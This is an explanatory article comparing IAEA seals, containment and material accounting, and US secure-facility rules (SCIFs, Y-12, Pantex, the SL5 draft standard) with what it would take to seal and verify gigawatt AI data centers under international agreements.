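# Can secure-facility sealing methods be extended to gigawatt AI campuses?

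## What does sealing a facility do?

In arms control, a seal is a device fixed to a door, container or instrument that shows whether anyone has opened it. Like the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle, it reveals tampering but does not prevent it. Nuclear inspectors have used metal seals since the 1960s. Separately, governments protect secrets in hardened rooms that outsiders cannot enter. More recently, researchers have proposed similar methods for data centers, so that rival states could check whether each side keeps to agreed rules on artificial intelligence (AI).

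The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the main user of seals, checks whether states keep their declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Its inspectors measure the material at a plant. Measuring everything again on each visit would be expensive, and in radioactive areas sometimes impossible, so between visits they rely on containment and surveillance, which combines physical barriers and seals with cameras and other sensors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the earlier count still holds if the barriers are intact and the cameras recorded no one. The inspectors then have continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken evidence that nothing has changed since the last inspection. The operator is the party that runs the facility and must show that it follows the rules. The verifier is the party that checks, which could be an international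 inspectorate like the IAEA or, in an agreement on AI, a rival state.

### The life of one seal

*Safeguarding the Future*, the IAEA's call for better seals, describes the basic task. An inspector closes a cask or a hatch, returns three years later and needs to know whether anyone opened it in the meantime. For decades the usual tool was a small copper and brass cap on a loop of wire. Before a seal is used, staff number it, scratch a random pattern into its inside surface, and record both. At the plant, an inspector confirms what the container holds, runs the wire through the hasp so that the lid cannot move while the wire is intact, and snaps the cap shut over the wire's ends.

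On the return visit the inspector looks for damage to the wire and the container, cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one back to Vienna. Staff there compare its scratches with the record, because otherwise an operator could break the seal, open the container and fit a copy undetected. The drawback is that the result comes only after the inspector has gone home. In 2022 the IAEA presented a successor made of aluminum and polycarbonate, with etched patterns that a handheld reader can check on the spot. The reader's software also logs who attached each seal, where and when. The agency verified 27,900 seals in 2021, so saving even a few minutes on each is worthwhile.

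A single-use cap seal is poorly suited to a door that has to open regularly. For such doors, the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes a reusable electronic "active" seal that monitors a loop, such as a fiber-optic cable, and logs every opening and closing. Inspectors can read some of these seals remotely.

Inspectors replace seals because of wear and also because of the risk of attack. White, Parada and colleagues (2024) point out in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* that the longer a seal stays in place, the more time an adversary has to plan an attack on it, and that the same is true of a seal design that stays in service for decades. Their own candidate, built at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, is a plastic disc full of colored beads that turn black when air gets in. Of 83 prototypes, one darkened though no one had tampered with it, and four more darkened when the team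 threaded the wire through. Later batches aged so much within three or four months that an inspector could have taken them for tampered ones. These were early prototypes, but a verifier has to investigate every false alarm.

A broken seal therefore starts an inquiry but does not settle it. Someone may have broken it by accident or in an emergency, and according to the glossary, the final answer comes from measuring the material again. A seal's job is to make such a step visible, as it did in Iran, but it cannot stop an operator who is willing to be seen. In 2005 Iran notified the IAEA, removed seals and moved to resume uranium conversion, and the agency's board met in emergency session within days. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts that Iran removed more seals at its Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006, and that the board then referred the case to the UN Security Council.

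Continuity of knowledge also lapses when inspectors cannot get in. The IAEA withdrew its staff from Iran after Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites there in June 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, released on 27 February 2026, reported that Iran had still given no access to the attacked sites. The agency could only estimate the enriched uranium stockpile as of 13 June 2025. Satellite images showed activity at some of the sites, but without access the agency could not confirm its purpose.

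### Sound walls and covered openings

An intact seal is evidence only that no one has separated the two pieces its wire holds together. If the operator can cut a hole in the back of the container, remove the contents, weld a plate over the hole and repaint, the seal will still be intact. The IAEA glossary therefore treats sealing as a system of three parts (the enclosure, the means of attaching the seal, and the seal itself), and an inspector has to examine all three.

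Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides for inspectors, states, "Containment is as important as the seal that closes it," and describes containment as a complex problem that is still neglected. Plant operators, not the IAEA, choose the casks, vaults and storage ponds, so inspectors have to vouch for enclosures that belong to the party under suspicion. There are partial remedies, such as instruments that induce electric currents in a container's metal and can detect cutting, drilling or fresh welds. If a cask is too heavy to lift, inspectors can seal it to something immovable so that they don't have to examine its underside. For a room or a whole building, they have to vouch for the walls, floor and roof.

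A sealed boundary is a closed surface, such as a fence, building shell, hall wall or equipment enclosure, on which someone seals, watches or guards every opening. A penetration is any pipe, cable, duct, door or vent that passes through the boundary. If even one penetration is not sealed, watched or guarded, the seals on all the others are worthless as evidence.

Operators of light-water reactors, the most common type, usually open the reactor vessel no more than once a year, so a seal on its head can show that it stayed closed between inspections. The Canadian CANDU design takes new fuel almost every day, so a seal would have to be removed too often to be useful. Instead, as *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) describes, permanent instruments count the spent fuel bundles as they move from the reactor vault to the storage pond. Where necessary, inspectors also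 monitor the vault's other openings to confirm that all the spent fuel passes the counter.

### Proving and protecting

The phrase "secure facility" covers two different aims. Nuclear safeguards are meant to let an outsider check an owner who may cheat. A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is meant to help an owner keep outsiders away from something valuable. It is a room or building that the US government accredits for its most sensitive intelligence.

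A seal lets an inspector detect that a door has been opened, but it does not keep the door shut. Suppose a building's owner has promised a rival state that nothing will leave through a steel door protected by a lock, an alarm and a guard. These protections help against a thief, because the lock takes time to defeat and the alarm brings the guard within minutes. They don't constrain the owner, who has the key, pays the guard, and can switch off the alarm and alter its log. An inspector from the rival state who finds the door locked therefore can't tell whether it was opened earlier. The inspector's own seal would provide evidence, because the owner could not open the door without leaving a trace. The seal would do little against a thief, since it would reveal the burglary only at the next inspection, perhaps months later.

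Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, distinguished the two kinds of safeguards because they saw the IAEA and its supporters borrowing equipment that Americans had designed to protect American plants. In treaty monitoring, they wrote, the possible cheat owns the building, the material and the fence, employs the staff, and can draw on an entire state's experts and money, far more than a thief or disloyal employee has. A plant owner can also keep the details of its alarm system secret, but an inspected state will insist on understanding any device that foreigners install, so a treaty seal has to hold up against an adversary who knows how it works.

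They even called it fallacious to think that a host's fences and guards can help with monitoring. They are right that the fence isn't evidence, since the owner can open a gate in it at will. But the claim may be slightly too strong, because a fence can reduce the verifier's work. The evidence would still come from the verifier's own equipment, but a fence limits where a truck can cross, so a verifier who watches those places with its own cameras and inspects the rest of the fence needs fewer cameras than one facing an open field.

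Under an agreement on AI, the same building would need to protect the operator's secrets and let a verifier check that the operator is following the rules. An AI company or its government has strong reasons to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that protects weights by restricting physical access and tightly limiting connections. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes that the operator is trying to break the rules undetected and that the verifier is trying to steal the operator's weights, code and data. Any inspector or sensor that provides evidence to the verifier could therefore also leak the operator's secrets. For the sensors that listen for stray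 signals, Cankaya proposes sending the verifier only an alarm when they detect a violation.

### Why AI proposals call for sealed facilities

Verification proposals concentrate on computing hardware because it is the part of AI development that inspectors can find and count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while large-scale development needs many physical chips in large clusters. Verification proposals include sealing for several reasons.

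One purpose of sealing a facility is to keep declared chips where they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech scheme in which states declare the data centers that house AI chips and inspectors check a random sample of the chips on site. Between visits, cameras and controls at the perimeter show that no chips have left. The scheme is nearly the same as nuclear accounting. They consider it technically feasible now but politically hard, because governments would have to admit foreign inspectors. The perimeter matters because a chip that gets out looks like any other computer part from a distance and is difficult to find again.

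Sealing also protects the verifier's own instruments. If an agreement covers what the chips compute, the verifier needs to know more than where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that record power use and other measurements. An operator with months alone in the room could rewire a tap or feed a sensor false readings. For the same reason, the IAEA has long sealed its equipment in the plants it inspects. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture.

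Cankaya doubts that seals alone will ever be enough here, and expects that cameras, sensors or guards of mixed backgrounds will also have to watch the hardware for the foreseeable future. Cankaya also argues that these protections need not be perfect. An operator that wants to cheat in secret fails if it is caught even once, so several imperfect layers and random inspections may deter it. This argument weakens if the operator can pass off each anomaly as a malfunction, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate anomalies.

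The most demanding reason to seal a facility is to control its data connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping an AI cluster's cables and passing the traffic through a gateway that strips out hidden signals. This works only if data can't get in or out any other way. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an operator would have to demonstrate that no other hardware in the building can transmit a signal of any kind, and that nobody could bring in such hardware without the verifier noticing. Transmitters and the drones that might deliver them keep getting smaller. The CANDU vault poses the same problem, except that spent fuel sets off radiation detectors, while data can leave through a thin fiber or a radio link.

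*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, would extend the idea to an entire data center, with tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could access. Few of these technologies are finished, and few have faced a determined attacker.

### From a cask to a data center

A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly houses computers. The computers sit in racks, tall metal frames arranged in rows in rooms called data halls. *Data Centers* (Livio, Gattie et al., 2025) describes the rest of a typical large site. The local utility supplies power, on-site generators provide backup, and batteries bridge short interruptions. Chillers and cooling towers remove heat, often with the help of water tanks, and network rooms handle the data going in and out. A traditional data center needs 5 to 10 megawatts of electricity,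 and an AI facility can need more than 100. The largest AI campuses are now approaching or passing a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

A storage cask is much easier to seal than a data hall. It has one lid, needs no cable and can stay shut for years. A data hall needs constant power and cooling, sends out data, and has technicians coming in to replace parts. A larger site means more wall for the verifier to examine, more penetrations to cover, more people going through the doors, and more false alarms because more seals are in use. These need not all grow at the same rate.

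Nuclear practice suggests that how often a facility is opened may cause trouble before its size does. Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel will receive about one sealed cask a day for several decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* concludes that having inspectors apply, verify and remove all these seals would strain the IAEA's resources. The agency lets operators either attach seals or remove them, but not both, so an inspector would still have to be continuously present at one or both ends of the route. Cameras, the obvious alternative to seals, are less suited to a busy door. According to the Sandia slides, they work best in storage areas where little happens, because ordinary activity is hard to distinguish from a removal.

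More money can buy more seals, cameras and inspectors, up to a point. Whether a gigawatt campus can be sealed depends on which security tasks grow with the size of the site, how fast they grow, and which become unworkable at any reasonable price.

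## How large are the nuclear sites that inspectors seal?

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. That year it had more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards and a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly traveled to them, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022). The average was about 21 seals per location. The IAEA verified 26,000 seals in 2023, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives a little over 24,000 for 2025, along with nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. Seal verifications fell although the IAEA reported for 2024 that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards were both still growing.

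The number of seals varies widely around the average of 21. The 1,300 include what the agency calls "locations outside facilities", typically universities, hospitals and firms with small amounts of nuclear material, where there may be nothing worth sealing. At a large enrichment plant, inspectors replace hundreds of seals during one annual check. The average also counts only seals checked in a single year, so a seal that stays on a cask for three years may be missing from the count in two of them. Some of the seals protect the agency's own cameras and instrument cabinets.

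Inspectors spent over 14,600 days in the field in 2021, or about 52 days per inspector and 11 per location. The seals average roughly two per inspector per day, so sealing can only be a small part of the work. A typical visit starts with the plant's accounting records. The inspectors then spend four to six hours inside, carrying up to 15 kilograms of instruments.

### A reactor and its spent fuel pond

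An ordinary power reactor holds its uranium in fuel assemblies, bundles of metal rods that stay closed for their whole life. The IAEA calls such a plant an item facility because inspectors can count what it contains. Between refuelings, inspectors rely mainly on the seal on the reactor vessel. Refueling a light-water reactor can take weeks, and according to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, cameras and radiation detectors record the operation so inspectors don't have to stay for it.

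Spent fuel goes into a pond, a deep pool of water that cools it and shields the staff from radiation. Operators need to reach into the pond, so cameras watch it, each taking a picture at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the interval has to be shorter than the fastest time in which someone could remove the fuel. The camera also has to photograph a moving item twice, because one picture doesn't show which way the item was going.

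On a visit, the inspectors stand on a bridge across the pond. One identifies each assembly through a camera while another checks it against the operator's list. They can ask the operator to move an assembly for a closer look. They also have a viewer that amplifies the faint glow of spent fuel under water, which a steel dummy would not give off.

At a CANDU reactor, about 20 sensors track the fuel bundles. After around five years in the pond, the fuel travels in a cask to dry storage nearby. A battery-powered neutron detector is attached to the cask, and gamma detectors record the loading of the storage silo. Once the fuel is stationary in the silo, inspectors can seal it and leave it for years. Only the operator's staff are at the plant day to day, and an IAEA team of two to ten people visits.

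At some research reactors, the agency also uses sensors on the cooling circuit to record the water's temperature and flow. Inspectors can calculate the reactor's power from these readings. If the power is higher than the operator declared, the reactor may have been making plutonium.

### A centrifuge plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and most power reactors need a higher share. A centrifuge plant raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in chains of fast rotors called cascades. The gas arrives as feed and leaves as enriched product or depleted "tails", all in steel cylinders. The same centrifuges could make uranium for a bomb if they were piped differently.

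The seals at such a plant are mostly on the cylinders. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes seals at both ends of a cylinder, on the valve cover and on the drain plug. Tails cylinders accumulate on site by the hundreds and thousands. To save labor, the IAEA has proposed sealing them in groups with electronic seals that it can read remotely. The document also mentions sealing the doors of the storage rooms.

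Inspectors don't seal the cascade halls, where enrichment takes place, and as of 2009 most operators or governments did not permit cameras there either, because centrifuge designs are both commercial and military secrets. Instead, the agency has the right to visit unannounced. Durst and colleagues put the number of these visits at 4 to 14 a year, with inspectors typically entering the hall within two hours of notifying the national authorities. They look for new pipes, valves or connections, and compare the hall with reference photographs that stay at the plant in an enclosure under the joint seal of the agency and the state. They can also point a radiation detector at the pipes that collect the product, and wipe surfaces with cotton cloth to pick up any dust from highly enriched uranium.

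Some plants have instruments that work between inspectors' visits. The agency first installed its online enrichment monitor at Iran's Natanz plant in January 2016. The monitor sits on a pipe and counts the gamma rays from uranium-235, while pressure and temperature sensors give the total amount of gas. It calculates the enrichment from these two measurements. Its parts are in sealed boxes, and a special paint shows any attempt to tamper with them.

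The agency's inspectors visit the plant either monthly or on three to six random dates a year. The annual inventory at a large plant can take ten inspectors five working days.

Inspectors' sealing methods work even in large buildings. Published estimates put the two underground halls of the main enrichment plant at Natanz at roughly 25,000 to 32,000 square meters each. Gaseous diffusion plants, an older type, were much larger because they pushed the gas through thousands of porous barriers. K-25, which enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1945, covered about 180,000 square meters, more than most data center buildings. However, the United States ran K-25 for its weapons program and the IAEA never inspected it, so it is not evidence about inspection. Natanz is a fairer test because inspectors worked there for about two decades and had to follow the uranium through halls several times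 the size of a soccer field.

### Why most of the plant can stay unsealed

The inspectors can leave the halls unsealed because uranium does not vanish. Whatever goes into a plant has to come out or still be there. For a given period they work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

With perfect measurements and an honest operator, the unexplained amount of material would be zero. Every weighing has some error, so the amount is a small number instead, and inspectors check whether measurement error could explain it. At an enrichment plant, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium within a year. If the unexplained amount approaches 75 kilograms, inspectors may measure more of the plant. If it stays near that level, the agency may declare an anomaly and report it to its board.

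This approach suits an enrichment plant because the machines hold very little material at any one time. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, the year's flow is much larger, so inspectors concentrate on the cylinders going in and out. They aim to have every receipt and shipment available for checking and to verify a random sample of at least 20 percent of the flow.

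Random checks only work if the operator can't change the records after learning that inspectors are coming. Some plants therefore use an electronic "mailbox", in which the operator records a figure for each cylinder soon after filling or disconnecting it. The operator cannot withdraw the entry and keeps the cylinder in a set place for a set time. An inspector who arrives unannounced can then pick a cylinder from the list and weigh it to check the figure.

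Accounting, however, can miss material that was never declared. If the operator brings in an unrecorded cylinder, enriches its contents and removes the product without recording it, the declared material still balances. The unannounced visits to the cascade hall exist largely because of this possibility, as does another check at some plants, in which the IAEA compares declared production with what the installed machines could have produced. The agency aims to detect the diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month. At the end of July 2025, less than two months after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, it reminded Iran that the check on its stock was already overdue.

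### Rokkasho, where the sums get harder

Japan's Rokkasho plant can reprocess 800 tonnes of uranium a year, separating out up to 8 tonnes of plutonium. The fuel arrives as countable assemblies, but the plant chops and dissolves it, leaving the plutonium in liquids and powders that inspectors have to measure. The IAEA calls this a bulk facility and generally inspects such plants more intensively than those that handle only countable items.

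Size matters here in a way that it doesn't at a reactor, because measurement uncertainty grows with the amount of material a plant handles. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. That is one thousandth of Rokkasho's yearly plutonium capacity. If the plant's measurements were off by 1 percent overall, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, ten times the threshold. A plant a tenth of the size with equally good instruments would have a tenth of the uncertainty, but the threshold would still be 8 kilograms. The problem is milder at an enrichment plant. One that takes in 5,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year receives about 35 tonnes of uranium-235, so the 75-kilogram threshold is about 0.2 percent of the flow. Durst and colleagues put the accuracy of a good cylinder scale at about 0.01 percent, though a complete balance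 also needs measurements of enrichment and of material stuck in pipes and traps.

At Rokkasho the agency makes up for this with instruments and people. It has more than 20 monitoring systems designed for the plant, with hundreds of neutron and gamma detectors. A secure network carries their data in real time to an IAEA inspection center on site, and inspectors are present around the clock while a plant of this kind is running. Seals protect stored material and the instrument cabinets, as elsewhere, but the agency could not rely on them for material that is constantly flowing between tanks. Rokkasho is the closest that nuclear safeguards come to permanent supervision of a large, busy industrial plant.

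### Can inspectors count chips the same way?

AI chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because inspectors can count them individually. Uranium gas can stick to the inside of pipes, and a hall with 100,000 chips has no equivalent problem. The random checks that Scher and Thiergart propose are this kind of item accounting.

The sample doesn't have to be large. Suppose an operator has replaced 1,000 of 100,000 chips with dummies. An inspector who tests 69 chips at random has an even chance of finding a dummy, the same detection probability that the IAEA uses for feed cylinders in routine checks. Testing about 300 raises the chance to 95 percent. If the campus has a million chips and the same 1,000 are missing, the inspector must test roughly 690 for an even chance and 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. As at Rokkasho, a fixed loss is harder to find in a larger total. But inspectors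 can reduce sampling error by testing more chips, whereas at Rokkasho the limit is the accuracy of the instruments.

Telling a real chip from a dummy would take more work than identifying spent fuel in a pond. Inspectors can recognize spent fuel by its radiation and glow, but a circuit board emits nothing so distinctive. An inspector would have to read a serial number that the operator could not forge, or make the chip run a test calculation. Inspectors would also need a mailbox or something similar for repairs, since operators regularly replace failed hardware.

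The larger difficulty is that counting chips can show whether any have been removed, but not what they have been used for. Inspectors at an enrichment plant need to know both things about its machines, and uranium accounts help with the second because inspectors can weigh the enriched uranium. A training run produces a file, which an operator can copy without using anything up, so a copy could leave the building without causing a discrepancy in the records of receipts and shipments.

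The closest equivalent to a mass balance may be comparing declared production with installed capacity. A verifier who knows the number of chips and the hours they ran can calculate the most computing the site could have done and ask the operator to account for it. This limits how much undeclared work the operator can hide, provided the verifier can also check that the declared jobs were what the operator called them. It is a weaker test than a mass balance because misdescribing a job leaves the total unchanged.

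The IAEA advises designers of enrichment plants that openings too small for people or nuclear material are "generally not of interest to safeguards." A verifier who only wants to keep chips in a building could likewise ignore openings narrower than a chip, but one who wants to control the data would have to account for them.

### Yongbyon, December 2002

Seals and accounts both depend on a government that lets inspectors return. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its small reactor and its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. The IAEA kept seals and cameras on them, and its inspectors lived near the site. On 21 December 2002, North Korean staff began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras at the reactor. Over the next few days they did the same at the pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods, the reprocessing plant and the fuel fabrication plant.

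The IAEA knew almost at once and said so publicly. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later said that it had reprocessed all the fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The seals worked as intended and gave governments months of warning before the plutonium could be ready, but those governments did not agree on a response that stopped North Korea.

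When inspectors regain access after a gap, they can use seals to decide where to begin. After the United States and Iran signed an interim accord in June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If a seal is broken, inspectors can measure the material again to find out how much is gone.

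Inspectors would learn less from a recount at a data center than at a nuclear site. An operator could cut the seals on a hall, carry out a forbidden training run for six weeks, and then let the inspectors back in, and their recount would find every chip still in its rack.

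## How large are the secret sites that governments secure?

Nuclear inspectors have to work with whatever building the operator has put up, but a government protecting its own secrets chooses the walls, the doors and the people inside. Some of the sites governments secure this way are very large, and the first detailed standard for protecting advanced AI systems borrows heavily from government methods.

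### The rules for a SCIF

The US Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 705 in 2010 to govern sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Builders take the technical details from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

A SCIF's floor and ceiling count as part of its perimeter and have to meet the same standard as its walls. The suggested wall for most SCIFs in the United States is fairly ordinary. It has three layers of wallboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound-deadening material between the studs and sealant along the top and bottom. Builders have to finish and paint it from the true floor to the true ceiling, including any part hidden above ceiling tiles. The paint also makes a fresh hole easier to notice.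 If staff will leave secret material out of safes and the site has no outer layer of security, the wall also needs steel mesh or plywood.

A SCIF has only one main door, with an approved combination lock and an access control device. Any other entrance needs official approval, and emergency exits must have an alarm that is always on. Designers should avoid windows where they can. Any windows they include must not open, and those within 18 feet of the ground need alarms.

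Pipes, cables and ducts should cross the perimeter in as few places as possible. Power should come in at a single point, and utilities that serve other parts of the building should not pass through the SCIF without special approval. A duct opening larger than 96 square inches, slightly more than a sheet of letter paper, needs steel bars or a grille unless it is less than six inches across in one direction. Builders also have to leave an access port so that someone can check the bars.

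Computers and cables give off faint emissions that someone outside could pick up and decode, so signals are covered by separate rules. The US government calls preventing this TEMPEST. An Air Force manual hosted by WBDG extends the term to sound and vibration, citing a smartphone whose motion sensor can record what someone types nearby. A certified specialist reviews the plans for a SCIF and recommends countermeasures, such as foil inside the walls or a nonconducting section in a metal pipe that could otherwise carry a signal out.

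When an alarm goes off, guards have 15 minutes to arrive if the secret material is locked in approved safes. If the material is stored in the open, they have five minutes, or 15 if the site has "security in depth", meaning an outer layer such as a guarded military base or a fenced compound with controlled gates. A data center would presumably fall under the open-storage rules, since its operator can't lock running computers in a safe.

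An accrediting official approves the design before construction starts. During construction, a site security manager inspects the work and has three business days to report any breach of the security plan. The official can accept a substitute for most requirements if it protects equally well. The last step is for the official to accredit the finished SCIF. The center warns that ready-made SCIFs may need changes before officials can accredit them, even if manufacturers advertise otherwise.

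Most of these rules apply to each wall, opening or alarm, so a larger building needs more of the same measures. Limiting a site to one main door and one entry point for power would be harder as the site grows.

### The Utah data center

Among sites with published figures, the closest precedent for a secure AI campus is probably the National Security Agency (NSA) data center near Salt Lake City, which broke ground in January 2011. Data Center Knowledge, citing Army Corps of Engineers documents, reported that it would be built as a SCIF, with 100,000 square feet (about 9,300 square meters) of computer space and 900,000 square feet of technical support and office space. Army Technology lists another 500,000 square feet for facilities such as fuel storage and an electrical substation. That probably explains why the NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011)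 gives a total of one million square feet, while WYSU's *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm* (2013) gives 1.5 million.

By the larger figure, the computers take up about 7 percent of the floor area. The site also has its own chiller plant, water storage and water treatment. The published figures don't show whether these are inside the accredited perimeter, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the design.

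Few people work there. At the groundbreaking, Senator Orrin Hatch predicted that construction and development would bring 5,000 to 10,000 jobs, and that the site would then have 100 to 200 permanent employees. If he was roughly right, most of the people who have worked on the site did so before it held any secrets, which is one reason the SCIF rules cover construction so closely.

The Utah facility is a large building but a small data center by current standards. The plans called for 30 megawatts at first and 65 after an expansion, so a gigawatt campus would draw about 15 times as much power as the expanded site. Its computer space is about a third the size of one underground hall at Natanz. Amazon and Microsoft run cloud regions for the US government's secret and top secret work. These may be larger, but their size and staffing are not public.

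### Y-12 and Pantex

The US nuclear weapons program guards far more land. Its plants follow the Department of Energy's rules for protecting weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. These rules are separate from the SCIF rules but rely on many of the same elements, including barriers, alarms, controlled entrances and hardened rooms.

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the site covers 811 acres (an acre is about 4,000 square meters), is 2.5 miles long and had more than 7,500 workers in 2022. An older Y-12 fact sheet listed about 500 buildings with about 7 million square feet of floor space, nearly five times as much as the Utah site. Pantex, in Texas, assembles and dismantles the weapons. It has about 650 buildings and its own water, sewage and steam plants, and Pantex says it mainly uses 2,000 of its 18,000 acres.

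Neither plant applies its strictest security to the whole site. Weapons-grade material stays in a "protected area", a zone with its own fences, sensors and entrances. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010), a report by the US Congress's auditors, gives figures from around 2008 for the six sites that were to keep such material long term. The shares below are calculated from its figures, except that Y-12's share uses the more exact 811 acres.

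| Site | Protected area (acres) | Share of the site | Employees | Guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantex | 389 | about 2% | 3,800 | 533 |
| Y-12 | 154 | about 19% | 4,440 | 509 |
| Los Alamos | 45 | about 0.2% | 15,000 | 350 |
| Nevada Test Site | 17 | under 0.01% | 5,500 | 234 |
| Savannah River | 16 | under 0.01% | 14,430 | 490 |
| Idaho | 9 | under 0.01% | 6,800 | 223 |

The number of guards grows much more slowly than the area. The protected area at Pantex is 43 times as large as the one in Idaho, but Pantex has only 2.4 times as many guards. Part of the reason is that a fence's length grows more slowly than the area it encloses. If both zones were square, the fence at Pantex would be six to seven times as long as the one in Idaho. The other reason is probably that a force that has to fight off an attack at any hour needs a few hundred people, even to defend nine acres.

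The six sites differ in terrain and work, and their guards also protect buildings outside the protected areas. Still, the comparison suggests that guarding a campus would not become unaffordable just because the campus was large. Technology can also replace some of the guards. ExchangeMonitor's *CNS, Union Agree on New Five-Year Contract for Y-12 Guards* (2018) reported that the Y-12 contract covered a little more than 360 guards, well below GAO's count of 509 ten years earlier, although the two counts may not include the same jobs. Between the two counts, the department had been buying sensors and heavier weapons to limit the cost of guards.

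An AI company would be guarding against a different threat. The weapons plants have machine guns, grenade launchers and armored vehicles because the department fears an armed group will try to seize bomb material. Someone trying to steal model weights would more likely bribe a technician or break into the network, and several hundred armed guards would do little to stop either.

Large perimeters also need constant upkeep. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the outside wall of the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. The fences and sensors were in place, but some cameras were broken, and guards had become so used to false alarms that they no longer took each one seriously. Oak Ridge Today reported that the repairs afterward included returning critical security equipment to service and making the alarm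 system more reliable.

### Why Y-12 shrank its high-security zone

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons plants, decided in 2008 that the strictest security zones were too big. A later site plan from the Y-12 National Security Complex lists a 90 percent cut in the plant's high-security area among its goals. At Pantex, the NNSA proposed a 45 percent cut, mainly by closing a storage area called Zone 4.

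Progress has been slow. Y-12 broke ground on its new boundary in April 2021, when ExchangeMonitor reported an expected cost of $160 million and completion in July 2025. Construction ended in early 2026, and Y-12 National Security Complex's *Major construction concludes on West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12* gives the cost as $260 million. The project took almost 70 acres out of a protected area of about 150, which is nearly half but far from 90 percent. The builders had to put up a new entrance building and six new sections of the fence-and-sensor belt. At Pantex, a Department of Energy description lists the building that would replace Zone 4 as on hold, so the old storage area has presumably stayed inside the fence.

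Y-12 therefore shrank its zone, partly to make it easier to protect and partly to save money. The plant's chief executive said that a smaller area makes security more focused and efficient. NNSA's *The West End Protected Area Reduction Project is Complete* (2026) attributes the expected savings of $300–500 million to the old buildings that are now outside the boundary. These buildings no longer needed protection, and workers can demolish them without security clearances, which makes the job much cheaper.

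The same problem could arise on an AI campus if the operator drew the boundary around everything, including offices, warehouses and parking lots. Moving the boundary later would be expensive. Y-12 took about five years to move its boundary, even though the owner, guards and builders all worked for the same department.

### How the SL5 standard applies these rules to AI

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest security level that RAND researchers proposed in 2024 for protecting AI systems. It is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out building and equipment requirements for this level. Version 0.1, which is described as a preliminary draft, was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, government specialists and data center firms. The requirements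 assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The draft divides a facility into Red Zones and Black Zones, terms taken from SCIF practice. A Red Zone is an area where people or machines may store or process protected information. Any system with a network path to that information must be in a Red Zone, so Black Zones contain only systems without one. A Red Zone needs continuous walls, floor and ceiling, radio shielding, conditioned power, and alarms with the same 5- and 15-minute response times as a SCIF.

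The SL5 requirements are stricter than the SCIF rules in several places. A SCIF should have an entrance vestibule where practical, but every Red Zone entrance must have one, with interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person slipping in behind the first. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit windows unless a safety code requires them. SCIF rules require a protected distribution system (a hardened and alarmed conduit) only for cables that carry unencrypted traffic, while SL5 requires one for the most sensitive cables whenever they leave a Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted.

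Those cables belong to what the draft calls a Weight Enclave, the part of the network where machines have direct access to the model weights. Its computers sit in shielded racks, and no enclave may extend beyond a single physical facility. A hardware limit on the rate of outgoing data is the backstop if every other defense fails. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, an undetected thief inside the network would need more than 11 days to send them out. This works only if the model is much larger than the answers it needs to send out, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled on specific limits.

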